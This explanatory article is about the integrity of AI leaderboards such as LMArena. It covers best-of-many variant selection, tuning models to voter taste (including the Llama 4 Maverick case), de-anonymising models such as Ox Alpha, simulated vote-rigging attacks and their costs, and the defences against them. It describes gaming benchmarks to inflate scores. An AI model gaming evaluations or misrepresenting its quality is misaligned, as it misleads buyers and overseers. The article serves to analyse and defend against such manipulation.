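Any stricter rule would mainly affect companies that test many variants, and these companies are now potential customers of LMArena. In September 2025 LMArena introduced a paid service, which its *AI Evaluations* describes as evaluation based on human feedback for businesses, model laboratories and developers. TestingCatalog's *LMArena launches AI Evaluations for enterprises and teams* reported that LMArena promised to evaluate commercial and open-source models the same way and to reserve a significant share of its resources for open models.

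Arena's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $30 million when the company announced a funding round in January 2026 (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). By June it had reached $100 million (Constantin, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026). Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October, up from $1.7 billion in January.

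According to Constantin, Arena's chief executive has acknowledged that this income depends on how much customers use the service and does not recur automatically. A laboratory that disliked a new rule could therefore cut its spending fairly quickly. This gives Arena an obvious reason to keep its largest customers happy, including by keeping their failed variants private, as they have reason to want.

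None of this proves that Arena has favoured anyone. Its policy allowed private results and withdrawals 18 months before it had a product to sell, so the revenue did not create them. Two days after announcing the paid service, the company extended the preliminary label to every model it had tested before release, which did little to help the big laboratories. The concern is that a company that depends on income from private evaluation will find it harder to make the results public in future.

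Even if Arena keeps its promise to treat every entry equally, a company with 27 entries is much more likely than a company with one to get a score inflated by luck. To be neutral between companies, Arena would have to publish scores that are free of that advantage.

Outsiders can check only part of Arena's work. It publishes its ranking code and some of its data so that anyone can audit the leaderboard. In May 2025 it promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from that July, but the April 2026 rules refer to "a fraction of the data collected from the platform". Even with all the public votes, an auditor could confirm only that Arena had calculated the published scores correctly. The auditor would also need the scores of the unreleased variants to tell whether a winner had been lucky.

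### What a provider should disclose

A provider does not have to wait for Arena to change its rules. It can publish the information itself when it announces the model, in a few sentences such as these:

> We tested 27 variants on Arena in March, with about 1,000 votes each. Their scores averaged 1,450, with a standard deviation of 23 points. We released the variant that scored 1,496, unchanged. In a second test with 1,000 new votes, it scored 1,484 ± 22.

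In the second test, which matters most, the provider enters the winning variant again under a new label and reports only the new votes, which had no influence on the choice. Before seeing the result, the provider must commit to publishing it, because repeating the test until it liked the result would bring the bias back.

If there is no time for a second test, readers can use the other numbers to estimate how much of the winner's lead is luck. The share likely to be real is 1 minus the noise variance divided by the variance of the measured scores. Here that is 1 − 11²/23², or about 77%. The winner led the average by 46 points, so its true lead was probably about 35, and its true score about 1,485. If the scores had varied by only 11 points, about as much as luck alone would produce, the winner's estimated true score would be no higher than the average.

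The count should include every variant whose votes could have affected the choice, even those that the provider withdrew early or that differed only in their system prompt. A company that tested a single variant should disclose that too, so readers know they can accept the margin of error as stated.

The word "unchanged" in the statement also matters. In April 2025 LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the Llama 4 Maverick entry on the leaderboard was a version customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). A score for one version is no evidence about another, however many votes it has. The provider should name the exact version it tested and list any differences from the released version, including in the system prompt and tools.

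The same bias affects A/B tests inside a company's own product. If a team tries ten variants on live users and launches the one with the largest rise in return visits, that rise is probably exaggerated. The team should test the winner against the current version again, with newly assigned users, and report the second result.

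## Tuning a model to the arena

A provider can also raise a model's Arena score by training it to write answers that arena voters prefer. Fresh votes remove luck from the score but not the effect of this training, because new voters mostly like the same things as earlier ones. The tuned model does win more battles, but if it is no better at anything else, the provider has overfitted it to the arena.

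### The loop from votes to training

Arena gives providers conversations from anonymous tests to help them improve their models, so tuning a model this way doesn't break any rules.

Suppose a checkpoint loses 300 of its first 500 battles. The provider's engineers read the conversations and may find an ordinary fault, such as misread tables, which they fix. They may also train on the votes. A common method is preference optimisation, which makes the model more likely to give answers like the winning ones and less likely to give answers like the losing ones. Alternatively, they can train a reward model to predict the votes and use it to score thousands of new answers. The provider then enters the new checkpoint under a new label and checks whether it wins more often.

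This training teaches the model whatever the winning answers had in common. If they were more accurate, the model may become more accurate, but if they were longer and more flattering, it will probably learn to write longer, more flattering answers instead.

Companies seldom publish what happens between one private test and the next. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment that made the full cycle of testing and retraining public, with AI agents doing the engineers' work. Ten agents each received the same base model from NVIDIA and had six days to turn it into an assistant. Visitors at a conference in San Francisco and online compared the assistants in blind battles. Each agent then received the battles and votes involving its own model and had three more days to train it before a second round of voting. NVIDIA's own assistant, built on the same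 base model, competed unchanged in both rounds as a reference.

With scores adjusted for length and formatting, eight of the ten models gained on NVIDIA's assistant, and the median gain was 28 points. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 207 points behind to 35 behind, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Since 61 tokens is only about 45 English words, some of the extra length was probably useful.

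However, the ratings rest on few votes: about 145 per model in the first round (795 usable votes in total) and about 200 in the second (1,096). The standard error of one model's gain is therefore more than 50 points, so only a very large gain, like that of the DeepSeek-trained model, stands out from the noise. All ten gains are also measured relative to NVIDIA's assistant, so an unlucky second round for that assistant would have raised every one of them. Finally, no agent trained for three more days without seeing the votes, so the experiment can't separate the value of the votes from the value of the extra time.

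### Who gets the data

A provider whose models appear in more battles receives more conversations to learn from. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated from battle counts that by spring 2025 Google had received 19.2% of the arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%, an average of about 0.36% each.

LMArena objected that an earlier version of these figures put open models at 8.8%, while its own statistics showed 40.9%. The lower figure covered only fully open-source models and excluded those whose developers release only the weights. In the revised paper, the two groups add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure, but the two sides still disagree about whether the distribution is fair. LMArena says it shows the best models more often for the sake of its visitors, and that the biggest laboratories often have several of the best models.

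A provider can collect a larger share of prompts by entering more variants. When Cohere went from one private variant to three, its share rose roughly in proportion, from 5.9% to 19.4%. Meta's 27 private variants would therefore have given it a lot of data as well as a wide choice of models.

A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt the arena sends there. Under the policy in force when the paper appeared, a developer whose model ran on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data from its battles. This limit mostly affected small laboratories and universities.

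The paper infers from the value of a high rank that providers probably train on the conversations they receive, but receiving them doesn't prove it. A company such as OpenAI gets far more conversations from its own app than from any arena, so the value of Arena's data is in showing what Arena's visitors ask and which of two answers they choose.

Developers without private access can use the data that Arena publishes. In July, LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations collected between 17 April and 25 July. Dominguez, in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, argues that Arena should release all its data. In his view, training on the test is unfair only when some competitors can do much more of it than others, so everyone should be allowed to do it.

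That would make the contest fairer, but it would not make the score more useful to a buyer. If every company tuned its models to the arena equally well, the ranking would fairly show whose models Arena's visitors like best. A buyer who wants a model to check contracts would still have to find out whether the tuning had helped with that task. Dominguez accepts that a high score means only that the community likes the model, and leaves it to readers not to infer more.

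### What the ArenaHard experiment showed

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also tried to measure how much training on arena data can help. The researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model, each on about 166,000 examples (1,300 steps of 128). The share of examples taken from arena battles was 0% for the first version, 30% for the second and 70% for the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covered instructions, mathematics, code and several languages.

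They then tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that LMArena had selected from visitors' questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge that has no connection with the arena.

| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
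| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26 percentage points, more than doubling (the paper's "112%" gain), while knowledge stayed the same or fell slightly. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about four points, so the rise is too large to be due to chance. The researchers didn't try to find the best settings, and thought a company with more data could do better.

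LMArena replied that the experiment isn't evidence about its leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human votes. The researchers had reason to use it as a substitute, since its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with rankings from human votes. But that correlation comes from comparing finished models by many developers, so it doesn't guarantee that a change that improves a model's results with GPT-4o as the judge will improve its results with human voters by the same amount.

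LMArena also argues that a live arena is hard to overfit because its prompts keep changing. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024, using software that scores how close two prompts are in meaning. On a typical day, about 75% of prompts had no close match on any earlier day. Many of the repeats were greetings or well-known trick questions, such as how many r's are in "strawberry". *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted only word-for-word matches and found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared in January 2025.

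These figures are compatible, and they support LMArena's position on memorised answers but not on learned style. Even when a prompt is new, such as a request for a poem about someone's three-legged greyhound, the model may have learned from thousands of other poems that voters prefer ones that rhyme and end happily.

The experiment has another weakness, which LMArena did not mention. The version with no arena data may have been trained on little ordinary conversation, so any large collection of real chats might have improved it. MMLU scores can't settle this, because a multiple-choice test doesn't require conversational skill. A fairer comparison would have replaced the arena data with chats from another source, then tested all the versions on open-ended prompts from a third source.

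The experiment still shows that data from the arena can greatly improve results on arena-like prompts without making a model more knowledgeable, but not how many points a company would gain on the live leaderboard. If human voters had judged as GPT-4o did, the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% would equal about 200 points. A finished commercial model would probably gain far less, because it has already had extensive training in conversation.

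### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) said the model offered excellent performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put the experimental version in second place, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same page invited developers to download Maverick, but the download was a different version. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta disclosed in small print that the LMArena version was "optimized for conversationality".

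LMArena responded within days that Meta's reading of the arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference. Willison (2025) reproduced the statement on 8 April. LMArena also promised to update its policies, published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, and added the downloadable version to the arena.

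In its battles, the experimental version gave consistently longer and more heavily formatted answers than its opponents, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). With style control on, which adjusts for length and formatting, it fell from second place to fifth, so those features explained only part of its advantage. The adjustment doesn't cover tone or emoticons, and some of the remaining lead may have reflected better answers.

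By 12 April the downloadable version of Maverick ranked 32nd on LMArena. That rank alone doesn't show that it was a poor model. The Decoder noted that neighbouring models often had very close scores, and that older Qwen 2.5 models ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more widely used. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* placed it 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time on a capability index that draws on many benchmarks. But anyone who chose Maverick because it was second on LMArena got a different version, which the site's voters liked much less.

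Meta did not apologise, and its spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants". She said the experimental version was optimised for chat and "also performs well on LMArena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI group, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. He said the uneven quality users reported came from outside services that had not yet set the model up properly. Setup problems might explain some bad answers in the first week, but not why one version wrote longer answers full of emoticons.

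The Verge found that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules. Willison, who had been impressed by the second-place ranking, told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless to me" because he couldn't use the model that received it.

The most direct admission came in January 2026 from Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, in an interview with the Financial Times. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him saying the results were "fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get higher scores, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had been "really upset" and had lost confidence in everyone involved. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that LeCun was leaving to found his own company. He was openly critical of Meta, but his account fits what Meta had disclosed in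 small print. It doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, since a company can enter a different model for each test without training any of them on the test's questions.

### Checking that the tested model is the one on sale

A buyer needs to know that the released model has the same parameters as the tested one and that the provider runs it the same way. The system prompt matters because one sentence in it can make every answer longer or friendlier. The sampling settings also matter because they control how random the choice of each word is, how long an answer may be and how much the model reasons before it replies.

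*RSI Arena* shows how to keep the model and its settings fixed. When an agent nominated a checkpoint, the platform copied the files to its own registry and recorded the system prompt and sampling settings. It then used the same files, prompt and settings for both the benchmarks and the human votes, so an agent could not have one version judged by people and another by the benchmarks.

Arena's present rules cover some of this.

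| What should match | How to check it | Arena's rules of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Compare file hashes, or a version number that the provider promises never to reuse | Written confirmation for a model listed before release, and removal if the released model differs |
| System prompt | Publish the text used in the test | The provider may choose one, with no duty to publish it |
| Sampling settings | Record them at the start and compare them at launch | Not mentioned |
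| Behaviour after launch | Collect new votes through the public endpoint, the connection that customers use | Required before relisting a removed model |

Arena now lists only models that the public can use or that the provider has publicly committed to releasing within two weeks, which would have kept the experimental Maverick off the leaderboard. If the provider misses that deadline, Arena removes the model until it can be retested through the model's public endpoint.

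The main gap is that the rules don't define "identical". A provider could truthfully confirm that the parameters were identical while testing the model with a system prompt that no customer will have. The rules also require written confirmation only for early listing. When a model goes through an ordinary anonymous test and is released later, they don't explicitly require the fresh votes to come through the public endpoint. Arena could close both gaps by requiring the confirmation for every model tested before release and listing the settings it covers.

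Even a perfect match would apply only to the programming interface. The independent developer mayerwin points out in *Arena AI Model ELO History* that apps such as ChatGPT add their own system prompts and safety filters, and that a provider may switch to a compressed, less precise version of a model at busy times. A company that buys access through an app should therefore test the app.

Sending the same prompts to both versions and comparing the answers is a faster way to find a mismatch than repeating the vote. Even with 1,000 votes for each version, a gap of nearly 30 points could be luck. Suppose the tested version averages 500 tokens per answer and the released one 300, with a standard deviation of 300 tokens for each. With 100 prompts, the measured difference would be about 200 tokens, give or take 83, which is too large to be chance.

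When an arena publishes battles, as LMArena did for Maverick, outsiders can compare the arena version's answers with the released version's. They should compare averages over many answers, because a model with some randomness in its settings will word the same answer differently each time. A clear difference in the averages proves that something has changed, but the versions may still differ even if their averages are similar.

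### Checking whether a gain carries over

These checks can't detect overfitting, because a provider passes all of them if it releases exactly the model it tuned. To detect overfitting, the team needs to keep a copy of the model from before the arena training and run both versions on tests not used in that training. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), which reviews earlier research, notes that preference-based evaluation only weakly constrains factual correctness, honesty and safety, so the tests should cover those areas.

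To see whether winning more votes also improves benchmark results, one must compare changes in the two. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, models that did well on benchmarks also tended to do well with voters, with a correlation of 0.73. But when the agents trained on the votes, changes in rating had no clear relationship with changes on the benchmarks (a correlation of −0.19). The median model moved only two percentage points closer to NVIDIA's assistant on the benchmarks. With only ten models, the true correlation between changes could be anywhere from roughly −0.7 to 0.5. Still, a team that relied on the 0.73 would have expected benchmark results to improve along with votes.

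Some held-out tasks should be ones that the arena can't include. In 2025, for example, Chatbot Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or about 3,000 tokens, so its votes couldn't have revealed a model's weakness with much longer texts. Meta advertised Maverick as able to handle a million tokens. The Decoder reported that on a test of understanding long stories, Maverick answered 28.1% of questions correctly at 120,000 tokens, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

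A lower score on a held-out test doesn't always mean the model has got worse. In *RSI Arena*, the model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash lost 18 points of benchmark progress in the second round, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in a format the scoring software could read. Answer format also affected the score of Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model in Maverick's family. Its score on Artificial Analysis' index rose from 36 to 43 when Artificial Analysis began to accept answers worded as "The best answer is A". The team should read a sample of the failed answers before deciding what went wrong.

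Formatting doesn't explain another change in the same MiniMax-trained model. Its score for harmful help on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests that a model ought to refuse, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The votes may not have caused this, because the agents' instructions never mentioned safety and many kinds of further training can weaken refusals. But a team that watched only the arena would probably have missed it, because few visitors make such requests. Every round of tuning therefore needs a new set of refusal tests, even if the previous checkpoint passed comfortably.

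Factual accuracy needs its own check because many conversations with chatbots barely test it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked a sample of 50 and found only 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of the 12 contained an error, and in two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but the errors were mostly plausible, such as slightly wrong figures or invented books by real authors. A voter in a hurry would be unlikely to catch them.

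A reliable comparison of a model's old and new versions needs answers from both to the same few hundred prompts. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) scored the accuracy of answers from Arena battles and found that the 20 most frequent models had average scores from 6.5 to 8.8, but that most of the variation was between answers by the same model. Comparing 20 answers from the old version with 20 from the new one, on different questions, would therefore mostly measure differences between the questions.

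Suppose a tuned version of a model gains 40 points on Arena, enough to win about 56% of battles against the old version, while its results on held-out programming tasks stay the same. The team checks 2,000 factual claims from each version and finds that the share of false claims has risen from 13% to 16%. The rise is probably real, since its margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points if the claims are independent, and somewhat more if false claims cluster in the same answers. If errors fall at random, the share of five-claim answers with at least one error rises from about 50% to 58%.

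The team shouldn't release that version, even though voters prefer it. The team can look for the cause by retraining on only part of the arena data, for instance without the battles that a confident wrong answer won. If factuality and safety had held steady, the 40 points would be a legitimate improvement in how pleasant the model is to use, and the provider could advertise them that way.

Votes from other people are also a useful comparison, especially if the product's users have little in common with Arena's visitors. The provider can run a small blind test with its own customers or look at another arena. Compar:IA, which is backed by the French government, has about 137,000 decisive votes in French on 116 models, according to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026). If a tuned model gains with Arena's visitors but not with other voters, the training has probably taught it one audience's taste. *What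 Wins a Vote?* also compares its style-adjusted rankings with outside leaderboards, rather than assuming that the adjustment made them a better measure of ability.

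## How anonymity breaks down and votes are manipulated

Anonymous testing assumes that voters don't know whose answers they are judging, and fresh votes, a fixed checkpoint and held-out tests don't check this. A voter who recognises a model may unintentionally favour a company they like, and one who works for that company or a competitor can bias their votes deliberately and repeatedly.

### How people recognise an unnamed model

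Users can often identify an anonymous model by asking it. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and four universities, found that when asked "Who are you?", every model tested named its company or model family more than 90% of the time. Researchers identified 64 private models this way for *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Arena discards votes once a model has named itself, so anyone who wants a vote to count has to identify the model from subtler clues.

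A model's writing habits can reveal its identity even when its name is hidden. Researchers from Google and universities collected 50 answers to each prompt from every model, then trained a simple program to pick out one model's answers by counting words. On English prompts, the program was right 92% to 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the researchers had chosen the prompts in advance.

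In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) used prompts that their program had not seen in training. Word counting then scored only 71% to 89% on prompts from Arena, while a small language model trained for the task scored 91% for GPT-4o, 95% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model did almost as well without seeing the prompt, so it was recognising writing style rather than how well the answer fitted the question.

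Image models are even easier to identify. In *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026) picked the right model out of 22 in 91% of cases, without controlling the prompts. For each prompt, they generated 30 reference images per model and found which model's images the unknown image most resembled. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) points out that the visual style that gives a model its competitive edge also identifies it, so hiding that style would damage the test.

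All of the trained methods need sample answers from the model being identified. Outsiders can't get these for an unreleased checkpoint, although they may notice that it resembles an older model from the same company. But the provider can query its own checkpoint as often as it likes, and if it runs the model on its own servers, it has a record of every answer.

Users of a stealth listing also see technical traces that arena visitors don't. Software called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before a model reads it. Tokenizers differ, so the same sentence might be 20 tokens for one company's model and 23 for another's. A programming interface normally reports this count. Error messages can also reveal the server software. A company that runs its own blind test should hide token counts and replace every error message with the same neutral one.

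### Who made Ox Alpha?

Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026, and programmers immediately tried to identify its maker. 极客公园 reported that its tokenizer, its error messages about reasoning settings and some of its phrasing closely resembled those of GLM-5.3, which Zhipu had released six days earlier. Ox Alpha also accepted images and video, while GLM-5.3 was mainly a text model, so some people guessed that Ox Alpha was an unreleased model related to GLM-5.3.

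A developer known as unclecode did the most careful work, using a tool that sends nine technical probes to an unnamed model and compares its responses with those of known models. SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports that Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3 on six of the nine, including all four token counts. No other company's closest model matched more than two of the four. Unclecode warned that "matching fingerprints prove shared infrastructure, not identity", since a company can run two models on the same system.

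Other testers suspected Xiaomi, which had listed models anonymously before, and one reading of the token counts suggested an OpenAI tokenizer. The developer's identity had practical consequences for American companies because in January 2025 the US Commerce Department had put Zhipu on its Entity List of organisations subject to export restrictions.

Zhipu revealed the model's identity within a week by releasing it as GLM-5.3-Flash on 26 August, as SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) reported. OpenRouter now names the company on the old listing. The fingerprints had pointed to the right developer but to a sibling of the right model, which is broadly consistent with unclecode's warning.

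Such guesses are sometimes wrong. When Hunter Alpha appeared in March, Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* reported speculation that it was DeepSeek's next system, but it was Xiaomi's. In Reuters' tests, the model's output described it as "a Chinese AI model primarily trained in Chinese", which fitted DeepSeek and several other companies equally well.

### How a mystery spreads weak evidence

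Ox Alpha's first well-known result came from a developer, Ben Davis, who tried it on ten tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. It passed about eight. Davis put Claude Fable 5 at 65% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 52% on the same tasks, and warned that such a small sample was unreliable.

The Wilson interval shows how unreliable. For eight successes in ten, the 95% interval runs from 49% to 94%, so it includes both competitors' scores. (Scores of 65% and 52% can't come from a single attempt at each of ten tasks, so Davis presumably averaged several. Repeating the same tasks reduces the luck in each attempt but not the luck in which tasks were chosen.)

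A larger community test put Ox Alpha at about 63%, according to 极客公园. When Davis ran the full benchmark, the model came out roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol, not well ahead of it. The two results are compatible. A model that passes 63% of tasks on average will pass at least eight of ten about 22% of the time. If five people each try it on ten tasks, the chance that at least one of them gets such a result is about 71%, and that person's post is the most likely to be shared widely. The effect is the same as when a provider publishes the best of several variants, but it can happen without anyone intending it.

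Another tester, Serafim Batzoglou, ran Ox Alpha on an abstract reasoning benchmark called INDUCTION. He needed 551 calls to get 87 usable results because of empty answers and connection errors. He couldn't tell whether the model or OpenRouter's connection had caused these failures. Ox Alpha scored below GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro and slightly above Gemini 3.7 Flash. If the model failed more often on hard questions, a score based only on the 87 results would overstate its ability. Someone choosing a model for daily work should count the failures, whatever caused them.

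Guesses about who had made Ox Alpha drew news coverage. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Zhipu AI shares jump* reports that the model processed more than 62 trillion tokens before its release, a record for OpenRouter, and that Zhipu's shares rose more than 12% after the announcement. The model was free, so the token count is weak evidence that people preferred it to paid models. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports Zhipu's statement that Chinese-made chips had handled every request, and investors may also have been reacting to that.

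Alibaba's HappyHorse had drawn similar attention about four months earlier, when it appeared without a company name in Artificial Analysis's Video Arena and reached first place, ahead of ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0. After several days of discussion, Alibaba confirmed that its ATH innovation team had made it. Many blind votes are better evidence than ten programming tasks, but readers who saw only the headline couldn't tell how many votes the lead was based on or how large its margin of error was.

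### How many dishonest votes move a rank

Someone who can recognise a model can vote for it whenever it appears. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* simulated this with records of about 1.7 million past votes, assuming the attacker identified the target correctly 95% of the time. Moving the fifth-placed model up one place took 322 dishonest votes, and moving it to first took 3,127. A model in 129th place, which had far fewer honest votes, needed only 381 to rise four places.

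In a large arena, any one model appears in only about 1% of battles, so moving the fifth-placed model to the top took 206,000 battles, most of which the attacker did not vote in. This rarity also makes 95% accuracy in identifying models less useful than it sounds. About ten in every 1,000 battles include the target, so a detector that wrongly flags 5% of the others will raise about 50 false alarms and find nine or ten real cases.

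New models' scores are easier to manipulate because Arena shows these models more often and they start with few votes. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as its opponents and has 1,000 votes, of which 50 are dishonest votes in its favour. Its win rate rises from 50% to 52.5%, which adds about 17 points to its score. The same 50 votes would add less than one point if the model had 20,000 votes.

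Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that attackers can also raise a target model's rank by voting in battles between other models, because the Bradley-Terry calculation connects all the ratings. In an idealised simulation with 20,000 rigged votes, attackers who voted only when the target appeared raised it by four places on average, while those who voted in every battle raised it by about ten. Most of the targets were older or smaller models ranked well below the top.

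Cho and Kim ran a more recent simulation on about 140,000 battles that LMArena released in July 2025. Moving OpenAI's o3 from fifth to first took 22,200 battles and about 3,100 dishonest votes. Their best detector did no better here than one that used only the number of words in an answer. It helped more with Llama 4 Scout, which started in 45th place, cutting the battles needed from 99,300 to 64,700. Better identification therefore reduces the number of battles some attacks need, but crude identification is enough for others.

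### Rankings that depend on a few votes

A ranking can be fragile even if every vote is honest. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, searched past votes for the smallest set whose removal would change the leader. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough. In both, one version of GPT-4 had lost to a much weaker model, and without those losses it took first place from another version of GPT-4.

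| Dataset | Votes | Votes removed to change the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 |

This result mainly shows that the two leading models were practically tied, which their margins of error would also have suggested. It is less worrying than it sounds, because nobody can delete two chosen votes from Arena's records, and the search picked them from tens of thousands after they had been cast. In the same study, removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games also changed the top-ranked team.

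Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged answers to carefully written questions. They may be right, but MT-bench also compared only six models, and a list of six is likely to have wider gaps between models than a list of dozens.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, tested reversing votes as well as removing them. On the same Chatbot Arena data, reversing three votes changed the leader. They had to remove five to do the same, perhaps because they treated ties differently. Putting a challenger so far ahead that the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped took about 13 times as many changes on average. Random changes barely affected the overall order. A reader who ignores small differences in rank therefore avoids most of this fragility.

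### Simulated attacks and documented ones

Every attack figure above comes from a simulation on past votes. The researchers did not run attacks on the live leaderboard, to avoid corrupting it, and their simulations leave out most of its defences. Cho and Kim describe their numbers as evidence of relative risk, not as estimates of what a real attack would require.

Some parts of a vote-manipulation attack have worked on the live Chatbot Arena site. Min and colleagues collected answers from three models there, and their classifier named the right model for at least 22 of 30 prompts in every test. The program that gathered data for *The Leaderboard Illusion* also got past the site's bot protection, but Arena would have discarded its votes, so this doesn't show that dishonest votes would have counted.

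In January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators said they knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. That statement is nearly two years old and covers only what they had noticed. A careful attacker would be hard to distinguish from an enthusiastic visitor, so the lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring.

### Defences and what they cost

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that attacking a leaderboard with no defences would cost about $440, nearly all of it for training the detector. Defences can only raise this cost, because an attacker with enough money can hire people to vote.

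Requiring a login forces an attacker to obtain many accounts. It also drives away some visitors and may change what the others ask, because people behave differently when they are not anonymous. A limit on votes per account has a similar purpose but is hard to set. The paper suggests the median user's activity as a possible limit, which would restrict half of honest users.

Refusing repeated prompts looked promising in 2025 because attackers had to train a new detector for each prompt, which cost about $2.20. The 206,000 battles in the earlier example would have cost them about $450,000. Cho and Kim's detector works on new prompts, which removes most of that expense.

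Anomaly detection compares each person's votes with the usual pattern. Attackers can evade it by voting in line with the public ranking whenever the model they are targeting is absent. The site could catch them by publishing a slightly altered ranking, but that would also mislead honest readers. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes for a model that had been very likely to lose. Even with a strict filter, their best attacks still moved the target up six or seven places. Such a filter also removes honest votes for weaker models, which makes strong models look stronger than they are.

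Publishing votes helps both auditors and attackers. Outsiders can recalculate the ranking and look for suspicious patterns, but in Min and colleagues' most realistic simulation, attackers with access to past votes gained about five places, compared with three for those who saw only the public scores. The published data also has a major limitation for auditors. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the data does not identify voters and that one person may have cast several votes. Adding a voter identifier would let readers link one person's conversations. Arena could instead publish, for each model, the number of accounts that voted and the share of votes from the most active ones.

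Arena said in January 2025 that it already had bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users, and that it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. Its rules of April 2026 emphasise openness and do not describe its defences against dishonest votes. Some secrecy is reasonable, because details would help attackers, but it prevents readers from judging how well the defences work.

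A provider can forbid its staff and contractors to vote while its model is being tested, and can ask the platform afterwards how many accounts the votes came from.

### Signs that an early ranking deserves little weight

- The announcement gives a rank or percentage but no number of votes or tasks. A score of 80% has an interval of 49% to 94% with ten tasks, and still 71% to 87% with 100.
- The model's lead is smaller than the margin of error for the difference between it and the next one.
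- The figure was the first that anybody posted, and nobody has repeated the test.
- The tester does not say how many calls failed or how they affected the score.
- The main evidence of quality is heavy use during a free period.
- People had widely guessed the developer before most of the votes came in, so the later votes were not really blind.
- The platform will not say how many accounts cast the votes.
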